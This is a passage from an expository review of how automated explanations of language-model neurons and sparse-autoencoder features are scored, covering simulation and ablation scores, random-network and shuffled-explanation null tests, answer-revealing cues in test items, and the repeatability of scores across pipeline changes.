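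The simulated values *s* must first be rescaled to match the neuron's activations, using *c* · *s* + *d*. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* notes that OpenAI set *c* and *d* from the correlation between predicted and true activations. If that means an ordinary least-squares fit, the average squared error is a fraction 1 − *r*² of the neuron's variance, where *r* is the simulation score. For small changes in an activation, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. So if the output were equally sensitive to the neuron on every token, the ablation score would be about *r*². Simulation scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would then give ablation scores of about 0.64 and 0.09.

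This would explain why OpenAI found correlation a reasonable proxy. The two scores should diverge when a neuron matters much more on some tokens than on others, because an explanation could be right on most tokens but wrong on the few where the neuron affects the output. The ablation score is also unstable for neurons that barely affect the output, since it is then a ratio of two tiny numbers.

Ablation scoring takes more compute than correlation scoring because it needs the same simulation plus extra runs of the subject model for every neuron. It was practical for image models in *Linear Explanations* because the simulator did not have to reprocess the images for each new explanation. *Linear Explanations* tested explanations on 10,000 images and compared the classifier's losses instead of using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Most later work on language models, including *NeuronScope* in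 2026, has kept the correlation score.

Even a perfect ablation score would not show what the full-stop neuron in OpenAI's example does to the output, because the score requires only accurate simulated activations.

### Explanations that hold in one corpus only

Before OpenAI warned about unfamiliar text, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT in each of four collections of text. The units were coordinates of BERT's final layer, not feed-forward neurons. For unit 221, the strongest sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set on its own would have supported a confident but different explanation.

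Two annotators then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were strongly activating and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from units and in 14 per cent of the random sets. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections. They found patterns for 82 per cent of random directions, so a clear theme in the sentences that activate a unit most strongly is poor evidence that the unit is special.

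This happens partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. The sentences in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly come from one part of that region, where neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. They therefore seem to share a concept, even if the unit doesn't represent that concept elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test each interpretation on several datasets.

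Holding back some excerpts for scoring does not solve this problem, because they come from the same corpus as the ones the explainer saw. An explanation of unit 221 as "questions about songs" could predict the unit's activations well on new Quora questions and fail on Wikipedia. The experiment used whole sentences, a different model and only 25 units, so the size of the effect in GPT-2 XL is unknown, but the problem would affect any simulation score computed on a single corpus.

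### Measures that miss a wrong explanation

Better measures can catch some of these errors. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework and tested 18 measures with missing and extra labels. A measure passed if the damaged labels lowered its score by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons. Only five passed: correlation on uniformly sampled text, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the overlap between concept and activation divided by their combined extent), and the area under the precision–recall curve. The team regards passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a measure is reliable.

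Recall failed the extra-labels test completely. The team showed that asking people whether an explanation fits a neuron's strongest examples is equivalent to measuring recall, so these raters cannot penalise an explanation for being too broad.

Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI uses for detection and fuzzing, also failed, registering the extra labels for only 54 per cent of neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and its explanation covers those 100 and another 100 on which the neuron is silent. Precision is 0.50 and the correlation is 0.71, but balanced accuracy is 0.9995 because the false alarms are only 0.1 per cent of the 99,900 inputs on which the neuron is silent. A detection test with 20 random non-activating excerpts would have about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the false alarms.

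Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, instead combine four measures of how well a description fits a unit:

- Clarity: a language model writes new text from the description, and the measure compares the unit's activations on it with those on ordinary text.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural excerpts for the described concept, and the measure compares activations on excerpts with and without it.
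- Purity: using the same ratings, this measures whether strong activations occur only on the concept.
- Faithfulness: the researchers change the unit's activation while the subject model writes, and measure how much more often the concept appears.

Puri and colleagues sampled 1,000 neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. The 10 per cent of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was worse, so the best-scoring descriptions were no better at accounting for everything that strongly activates a neuron. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They suggest that Transluce's explainer, which was trained on descriptions with high simulation scores,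 had learned to produce the kind of description that scores well in simulation.

They also compared neurons and SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Neurons score higher on clarity, and features score higher on the other three measures, so a researcher could report either kind of unit as better described by choosing one measure. Features score lower on clarity partly because their descriptions are too imprecise. For example, one feature described as "belt" responds to having something "under one's belt" but not to sentences about ordinary belts.

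Neurons score very low on faithfulness, but some of the gap between neurons and features could come from a difference in how the two are tested. For neurons, the test multiplies the existing activation, which is often near zero, so even a large factor may change little. For features, it starts from the largest activation seen in the dataset. The measure also misses neurons whose role is to suppress a concept.

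### Describing what a unit does to the output

An explanation written from the text that activates a unit may fail to describe the unit's effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well explanations describe what activates a unit and how well they describe its effect, using SAE features from three models and 2,560 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

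In their input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more strongly on average. In the output test, the researchers hold the unit at a high activation while the subject model continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random units. A language model reads the three sets of continuations and picks the one that matches the description, which it would get right one time in three by guessing.

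They compared ordinary descriptions, written from strongly activating text, with descriptions from two methods that need less computation. One multiplies the unit's output weights by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores, which shows the words the unit promotes. The other amplifies the unit and records which words become more or less likely. The ordinary descriptions generally did better on the input test, while those from the other two methods did better on the output test, often by large margins. The same was true for the Llama neurons when the ordinary descriptions came from Transluce, which had chosen them from many candidates by simulation score. Combining all three sources generally did better on both tests than any single method.

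One SAE feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these input and output descriptions suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the researchers judged the input and output descriptions similar in 41 per cent of cases and saw no clear relation in 13 per cent.

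OpenAI found that correlation is a reasonable proxy for ablation, but this doesn't establish whether high-scoring explanations of such units are true. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues' finding that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervention. Ablation tests whether predicted activations preserve the model's output, while the intervention score tests whether the explanation describes the effect of changing the unit.

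The output-based descriptions also helped to find text that activates features that had seemed inactive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because they never fired on its text, and wrote prompts from the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream and 9 per cent of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were only a start-of-text marker followed by a single token.

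### Averages built on partly wrong explanations

GPT-2 XL has so few high-scoring neurons that replacing their scores with stricter ones would barely change its mean score. But it could change the share of neurons scoring above 0.8, which depends entirely on these neurons.

If 0.6 per cent of model A's neurons scored above 0.8, against 0.3 per cent of model B's, but an audit confirmed only 30 per cent of A's high-scoring explanations and 60 per cent of B's, then both models would have confirmed explanations for 0.18 per cent of their neurons, and A's twofold lead would disappear. The confirmation rate could easily differ between models, because scoring misses more false alarms in neurons that rarely fire and because the scoring corpus may be closer to one model's training data than to the other's. Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for only one model.

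The same problem affects mean scores, though less visibly. The difference between two models' means would still be right if false alarms and missed firings inflated every model's scores equally, but the audit gives no reason to expect this. The errors depended on the kind of explanation, and precision was 0.78 for explanations about the form of words and 0.62 for the others. A model with more neurons that respond to spelling would therefore have more trustworthy explanations at the same average score.

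Researchers could test whether explanations are true by auditing a random sample from each model and reporting precision and recall beside the average score. A sample of 300 per model would estimate the share of confirmed explanations to within about five or six percentage points. That is enough to detect the hypothetical gap between 30% and 60%, but not a difference of one or two points.

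## Tests with random models and explanation-free rules

The audits above compared explanations with text. In a null test of the score itself, researchers remove what the score is supposed to measure, repeat the procedure and see whether the score falls. Suppose a layer's neurons have an average score of 0.15, which drops only to 0.14 when each neuron is given another neuron's explanation. Nearly all of the 0.15 would then come from something other than the explanations.

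### Networks with random weights

A network whose weights are random numbers can't predict text, and it has learned no concepts for an explanation to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automatic scores fall for such networks. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It covers SAE features, not neurons, in Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained a new SAE on the residual stream for each version of each model:

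- **Trained:** the published model.
- **Random weights and embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, including the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. The noise has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix, which keeps the weights at their usual scale.
- **Random weights, trained embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings.
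- **Initial weights:** Pythia as it was before its first training step.
- **Noise input:** the trained model, but with fresh noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs. The word "grams" then looks different to the network at every occurrence, so explanations should do no better than chance.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and then judged marked excerpts in the fuzzing test. The team reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

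The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and both scored far above the noise-input control. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect that the larger SAEs they trained on larger models have more specific features, which are easier to recognise. Because the rise also occurs in untrained networks, it can't be credited to what larger models learn.

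Scores generally fell in later layers in the models with up to 410 million parameters, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, the trained version scored worse in its later layers.

The paper plots averages over 100 features and lists individual scores for two randomly sampled features at every fourth layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each number in the table is an average over eight of these sampled features. The table also gives their token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. An entropy of 0 means the feature fires on a single token.

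| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise input | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the random networks scored higher than the trained one. Eight features are too few to establish the size of the gap, but someone ranking the networks by average score could easily conclude that training made the later layers less interpretable.

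Heap and colleagues tested whether their SAEs were too poor to show a difference. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for two of the models, and so did changing the size and sparsity of the dictionary for a third. They also trained a tiny SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model. This SAE had only twice as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, with four active at a time. It reconstructed the model's activations much worse, but its features had similar automatic scores. The scores did drop sharply in later layers when an SAE had been trained on only a million tokens.

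### Why a random network has explainable features

The residual stream starts with a token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. Even when the layers are random, the word "vegetables" has the same embedding each time and leaves a similar trace in every later layer, which an SAE can find. In layer 24 of the fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires only on "vegetables". The explainer described it that way, and the explanation scored 0.96. The explanation is correct, but the regularity it describes comes from the text.

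Heap and colleagues give a short argument for why random weights don't destroy such structure. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active features *z* out of many possible ones, so that *x* = *Dz* + noise, where each column of *D* is one feature's direction. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The same few features are active, but their directions have changed from *D* to *WD*. An SAE trained on the output can learn the new directions in the same way as the old ones.

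Real layers also contain activation functions, so the team passed artificial data through a small untrained feed-forward network. One dataset combined known sparse features, and the other was Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs could represent the sparse dataset with far fewer active features than the noise. Afterward, the difference nearly disappeared, which suggests that a random network makes its output look sparse regardless of its input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the structure already present in text matters more in the Pythia models.

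Entropy, which measures the variety of tokens a feature fires on, distinguishes the trained networks from the random ones, although the scores do not. It rises with depth in the trained model. In the random versions, features that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained network had features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well. One in layer 20, which the explainer described as initial or partial segments of surnames, had an entropy of 0.64 and scored 0.90.

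Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, because simpler structure in the text or the architecture can produce the same average. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They regard entropy as a first attempt at a measure that would distinguish learned computations from simpler structure. It is a crude measure, since the noise-input control also had high entropy, and it helps only alongside the score.

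### Random autoencoders, and what carries over to neurons

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained subject model, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the encoder at random values, so the text that activates each feature depended on chance, and training could adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder. In another they fixed the decoder at random values instead. In a third they let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

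The restricted SAEs used as baselines reached an automatic interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, though this comparison rests on a single training run. They also came close on other standard tests, such as how well single features identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72). So SAEs could get most of the score without freely learning their features. This fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT look about as meaningful as its units.

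Neither study scored neurons, which may well give a different result. An SAE can learn directions in a random network that carry a token's identity, but a neuron's direction is fixed. In a random network, that direction would line up with a single token only by chance, so the neuron would respond to an arbitrary set of tokens. A short description would not predict its activations well, though a lookup table might. The average simulation score of random neurons could therefore be close to zero. If so, training would account for more of a trained network's score of 0.15 than the SAE results suggest.

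The random-model test is easier to run on neurons than on autoencoder features because it needs no autoencoder. A researcher would replace the model's weights with random ones, then repeat the explanation, simulation and scoring. The scores would need careful interpretation, because random neurons may fire on a much larger share of tokens than trained ones, and activation density affects the score by itself. A fair comparison would include the activation density of both sets of neurons alongside their scores.

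### Scoring GPT-2 XL's neurons without reading the explanation

The other way to build a null test is to keep the subject model unchanged and remove the explanation. In a single-author preprint, Chen looked for explanation-free rules, which predict the answers from how the test items were built, for example from an excerpt's place in a list, and ignore both the explanation and the text.

OpenAI's released files include each neuron's explanation, scoring excerpts, true activations and GPT-4's simulated activations, which is everything needed to try this on neurons. Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and noticed that the files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. A rule can therefore predict 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for all others without using a language model.

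| Predictor | Information used | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation of each excerpt | True activations | 0.288 |
| 1 on the first five excerpts, 0 elsewhere | Order of the excerpts | 0.227 |
| Jev | Explanation and text | 0.197 |
| GPT-4's published simulations | Explanation and text | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as simulator | Explanation and text | 0.125 |
| Jev with a shuffled explanation | Another neuron's explanation, and text | 0.017 |
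| 1 on the centre token of each excerpt | Position | 0.004 |

The top row shows the highest possible score for predictions that are constant within each excerpt. The excerpt-order rule scored about four-fifths of that and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

GPT-4's simulator never saw the order of the excerpts and had to work out from the explanation which ones should be active, so this does not show that GPT-4 cheated. The rule shows how high a predictor can score by knowing only which excerpts should be active. GPT-4 scored lower, even with an explanation that could also have told it which tokens to pick. A score of 0.16 on a top-and-random set is therefore weak evidence that an explanation identifies the right tokens.

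Jev is a newer commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen had it rate every token on a ten-level scale and took the expected level as the simulated activation. It scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Chen had preregistered this comparison, fixing the test and the wording of its possible outcomes before the full run. But 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead came from the between-excerpt part of the score and only 0.010 from the within-excerpt part, and Jev had no lead in rank correlation. Its training data are secret and could include OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023.

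Shuffling the explanations tests whether a scoring model uses the explanation it is given. Giving Jev another neuron's explanation cut its mean score from 0.197 to 0.017, so almost all of its score depended on having the right explanation. Two small open models of the same type scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the same inputs, no better than with shuffled explanations, so they were useless as simulators here. Jev passed the shuffling test but still scored below the excerpt-order rule, which measures how easy the test items are.

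A shuffled control detects scoring models that ignore explanations, but it does little to detect explanations that are partly wrong. For the "don't stop" neuron, the over-broad explanation "the word stop" would easily outscore a description of an unrelated neuron, and so pass the control.

### Marks that give away the answer

Fuzzing has a more obvious weakness, at least in one large public collection. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Chen examined 1,001 runs on 500 random features. Each run has twenty activating excerpts and five non-activating ones.

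The activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cut them around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3 per cent of them, the peak falls on the ninth token. If a feature fires on units of weight, an activating item will nearly always have "grams" or "pounds" marked in the middle. The software marks non-activating items at random positions, but it starts from the same seed each time, so the marks land on the same few positions in each item and almost never on the ninth.

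A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Language models that were given the explanation and judged the same items averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were instead at truly random positions, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, no longer clearly higher than the judges' accuracy. A different rule, based only on the number of marks, avoids this uncertainty and scored 0.969. The software marks a token in an activating excerpt only if its activation is at least 0.3 of the excerpt's maximum, but it decides how many marks to put on non-activating excerpts by counting every active token. Non-activating excerpts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating excerpts.

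How much any such rule can score depends on how differently the two groups of items carry their marks. If *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the distributions of some property of the marks among activating and non-activating items, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose that activating items have two marks in 80 per cent of cases and four in the rest, while non-activating items always have four. TV is 0.8, and the rule "yes if there are two marks" scores 0.9, the highest possible. If the software copied its marks for non-activating items from the activating ones, TV would be 0 and no rule of this kind could beat guessing. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test set with it.

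Changes to the software have so far stopped some explanation-free rules from scoring well, but not others. Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring software, no longer centres excerpts by default, but it marks one particular position in every non-activating excerpt. Only 4.3 per cent of activating excerpts have a mark there, so a rule that answers "no" whenever that position is marked scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with delphi's code. Newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B use long excerpts in which the peak activation can be anywhere. On these, the centre rule fell to 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the judges, on a small sample of 27 runs.

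The language models used as judges don't seem to have relied on the position of the mark. Chen found only 16 items per judge on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and the judges got most of them right. They accepted nine or ten of the eleven activating excerpts with no mark in the centre and rejected all five non-activating excerpts that had one. Their accuracy on a feature did rise somewhat with that of the counting rule (a rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have noticed the number of marks, or some features may be easier for both the judges and the rule.

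A model trained on such items can learn the cue. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same encoder trained without any explanations reached 0.438, or 83 per cent as much. On ordinary text, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193. Fine-tuned simulators can therefore score misleadingly high when they are evaluated on excerpts built the same way as their training data.

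### Natural windows

Chen then built a test set without the position cue. For 49 of the GPT-2 Small features, it used 64-token windows of ordinary web text, five containing an activation and five chosen at random. In the windows with an activation, the strongest one fell at a random position. A rule that always predicted an activation at the same position scored only 0.015, even with the best position picked after seeing the answers.

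On these natural windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The windows still mix active and random text, so predicting each window's true mean activation would score 0.166, which is below Jev's score. Telling tokens apart within a window accounted for 0.285 of Jev's score. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted in the way OpenAI prompted its simulator, scored 0.194, against 0.019 with shuffled explanations. Given suitable text, simulation scores can therefore measure how much an explanation helps a model predict activations. These tests used SAE features, and the corresponding test on neurons would need natural windows for GPT-2 XL.

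Chen first tried to build such a set by joining four of Neuronpedia's short excerpts into each passage. This produced four predictable peaks, and a rule that predicts those peaks scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476. The text also needs the special token that marks its beginning. Without it, the first real word gets an enormous activation, and features fire there that should not. Recomputed activations had a correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's published values without the token, compared with 0.98 when it was included.

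Natural windows do not solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found. An explanation of the "vegetables" feature in a random network would score just as well on them, because the explanation is true. A comparison between models needs test items that don't give away the answers and evidence that an untrained network would not have scored the same.

### Whether the cues change a ranking

Easy test items would not harm a ranking of features if they raised every feature's score by the same amount. To test whether they do harm it, Chen preregistered a comparison of three rankings of the 49 features, based on their scores on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts, their scores on natural windows, and the scores of the rule that predicts activation at the centre token. Easy items would count as harmful if the centred-excerpt ranking matched the rule's ranking more closely than it matched the natural-window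 ranking.

The centred scores agreed more closely with the natural windows than with the rule, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.51. Chen concluded that the cue affects the scores but had not been shown to harm the ranking. The test is not very sensitive, since on artificial rankings it reliably detected harm only when the cue made up about 70 per cent of the mixture. It also used only one scoring model, on features from one SAE.

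Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the centred excerpts to 0.331 on natural windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the latter. Part of the fall may come from the longer windows and the larger share of random text. The result is fairly reassuring for choosing the best-explained features within one dictionary. Comparing models is less safe because it relies on averages, which changed here. If one model's test items are easier than another's, its average rises even when its features are ranked correctly. Chen didn't test comparisons across SAEs or pipelines.

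### Baselines to report beside a model-level score

Chen recommends publishing the best explanation-free rule next to every score. This recommendation and the work on random networks suggest a short list of baselines for any claim that one model is more interpretable than another. Each baseline should use the same neurons and excerpts as the main score, except the random network, which needs its own. The numbers here are invented.

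| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation score | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| With shuffled explanations | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Best explanation-free rule | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Model A leads by 0.04 on the usual measure. Both models pass the shuffled control, so the simulator is using the explanations. But a rule that ignores the explanations does better than the simulator on A's excerpts and worse on B's, which means that A's excerpts are easier. A random network with A's design also reaches most of A's score, while training accounts for much more of B's score. The raw lead therefore doesn't support calling A more interpretable. Correlations aren't additive, so it is better to report all the rows than to subtract one from another to get a corrected score.

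The explanation-free rules need only activations the researchers already have, so they take almost no compute. They should be fixed in advance, because picking the best of many rules inflates the score, just as picking the best of many explanations does. Shuffled explanations require another round of simulation, though a random subset of neurons may be enough. Chen used 100 of the 400 neurons to check the two small open models. The random network takes the most compute because its neurons need new explanations as well as new simulations.

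## How far the scores repeat when the pipeline changes

Comparing two models by their average scores also assumes that rerunning the same procedure would give roughly the same numbers. A team at ETH Zürich tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by repeatedly explaining and scoring the same SAE features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The study has no results for neurons.

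### What the team varied

The features came from one layer each of two subject models: Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B Instruct, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times as large. The team aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and took 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, did all the scoring and wrote most of the explanations. Four experiments each changed one thing:

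- Corpus: the team explained and scored the features separately on the Pile (the SAEs' own training text), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
- Draw: five times over, the team picked ten passages at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and produced a new explanation and new scores.
- Explainer: GPT-4o mini wrote explanations from the same ten strongest passages as Gemini Flash.
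- Paraphrase: Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and the team scored all four versions on the same passages.

Every explanation received simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. The purity score, from Puri and colleagues, is high when strong activations occur only on the described concept.

### The intraclass correlation

The team measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

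ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score varies from run to run. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score and about 0 if a feature's first score does not help predict its second. Estimates can fall below 0 when scores vary more within features than between them.

Suppose three features score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a first draw. The table shows three possible second draws and, for each, the ICC over both draws, calculated with the version of the ICC that the team used for draws.

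| Second draw | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Mean | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Same scores, other features | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Every score 0.3 lower | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

If features swap scores when the pipeline changes, every feature's rank can change while the mean stays the same. A change that lowers every score by 0.3 shifts the mean but not the ranking. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) mixes these two kinds of change, so a comparison of models needs separate evidence about rankings and means.

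### Whether single features keep their scores

The team treats an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything higher as good. These are the values for Pythia:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Draw | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |

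Simulation scores agreed closely when only the wording changed and moderately when the explainer changed, but were unrelated across draws and across corpora. The pattern was the same in Apertus, where the simulation ICCs were 0.930 for paraphrase, 0.435 for explainer, −0.049 for draw and 0.155 for corpus.

The paraphrase result may slightly overstate how well the scores repeat, because the same model reworded the explanations and scored them. When GPT-4o mini did the rewording instead, the ICC for simulation on Pythia fell only to 0.797.

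A low ICC can also mean that the features hardly differed. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 in every experiment, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so there was little lasting difference to detect. In the draw experiment, detection scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06 across features. Simulation scores varied much more, so their ICC near 0 is more worrying.

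The team also checked whether the same features scored highest in each run. It divided the overlap between two runs' top-ten lists by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation on Pythia, this ratio was 0.82 across draws and 0.68 across corpora, which is no better than chance. In a pool of this size, that means the two lists usually had no feature in common. The ratio was about 12 across explainers and 28 across paraphrases, or roughly four and seven shared features out of ten. Unlike the ICC, this test ignores any shift that affects all features equally, so it confirms that the rankings themselves changed between draws.

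In at least some cases, simulation scores varied even though the explanations barely changed. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. The detection score was 0.650 every time. Comparing the explanations from two runs takes little compute, but it would have missed this variation.

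Score changes between corpora are harder to interpret, because the feature itself may behave differently in different text. One Pythia feature scored 0.874 on the Pile, where the explainer linked it to bacterial species and infection, and 0.793 on GitHub code, where the explainer linked it to computer viruses. Both explanations could be right if the feature represents infection in a broad sense. Another feature scored 0.813 on the Pile, where the explainer linked it to descriptions of products and services, but only 0.444 on Wikipedia, where the explanation was "disclosures, revelations, or directives".

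The researchers argue that specialisation can't explain all of the change, since scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. However, the overlap ratio they cite for this pair, 0.68, appears in their results table as the ratio for all four corpora together. This makes the evidence about the two similar corpora weaker than it looks, so the corpus ICC is best read as an upper limit on how much of the change is noise.

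### Whether averages repeat

Most comparisons of models use averages, and in three of the four experiments the averages changed far less than the individual scores. The table gives the lowest and highest mean simulation scores on Pythia as each part of the pipeline was varied. The last row compares three SAE designs with the pipeline unchanged.

| What changed | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Gap |
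|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.740 | 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Paraphrase | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.036 |
| Corpus | 0.567 | 0.705 | 0.138 |
| Draw | −0.124 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| SAE design | 0.602 | 0.756 | 0.154 |

Mean scores for the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia were between 0.663 and 0.705, and only code was clearly lower. The researchers describe mean scores as stable across most conditions, but say this hides changes in the scores of individual features. The mean simulation score, however, varied widely across the five draws, which gave 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124.

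The means for Apertus on its five draws were 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, almost the same sequence. Two models with different features would not normally score high and low on the same draws. Something common to both runs probably made some draws easier than others, such as a fixed random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of passages. The negative mean is also odd, since uninformative explanations would average about 0.

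The scoring prompt is another possible cause. The researchers describe simulation as a correlation over tokens, but in the prompt they print, the simulator gives one number per passage. If the experiments used that prompt, each score was computed from only a few numbers. Random guesses would produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten passages and 0.23 over twenty, compared with 0.21 to 0.35 within the five Pythia draws.

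The draw result may therefore not apply to simulation as OpenAI designed it, with a prediction for every token. With token-level predictions, Choi and colleagues' scores for Llama neurons differed by only 0.04 on average between two sets of excerpts.

### The pipeline against the SAE's design

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* mainly argues that pipeline choices account for more of the variance in scores than SAE design does. It compares three designs: a standard SAE, which penalizes activity; BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

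For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for far more of the variance than the design does, though the figures differ between the paper's text and its table. The text gives 59 per cent for the draw and less than 7 per cent for the design. The table gives 50 and 2 per cent, with 38 per cent for the corpus, 5 for the explainer and 4 for paraphrasing.

The variance shares for corpus and design measure different kinds of change. On Pythia, mean scores differed by up to 0.138 between corpora and 0.154 between designs, yet the corpus accounts for 38 per cent of the variance and the design for 2 per cent. This is probably because the corpus share includes score changes in individual features, which mostly cancel out in an average. The design share can't include such changes because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so only the averages can be compared.

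The split is therefore a good reason to distrust a single feature's score, but it is not enough to show that a difference between two averages is unreliable. The change in the mean from draw to draw is stronger evidence of that, because it was about four times as large as the gap between designs.

The researchers also express the gaps between designs as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The largest gap on Pythia was in simulation, where Matryoshka scored 0.602 and the standard SAE scored 0.756 (*d* = −0.44, a small to medium effect). For the same pair, *d* was 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity. Matryoshka was slightly ahead on detection, at 0.678 against 0.658, so which of the two designs ranks first depends on the metric.

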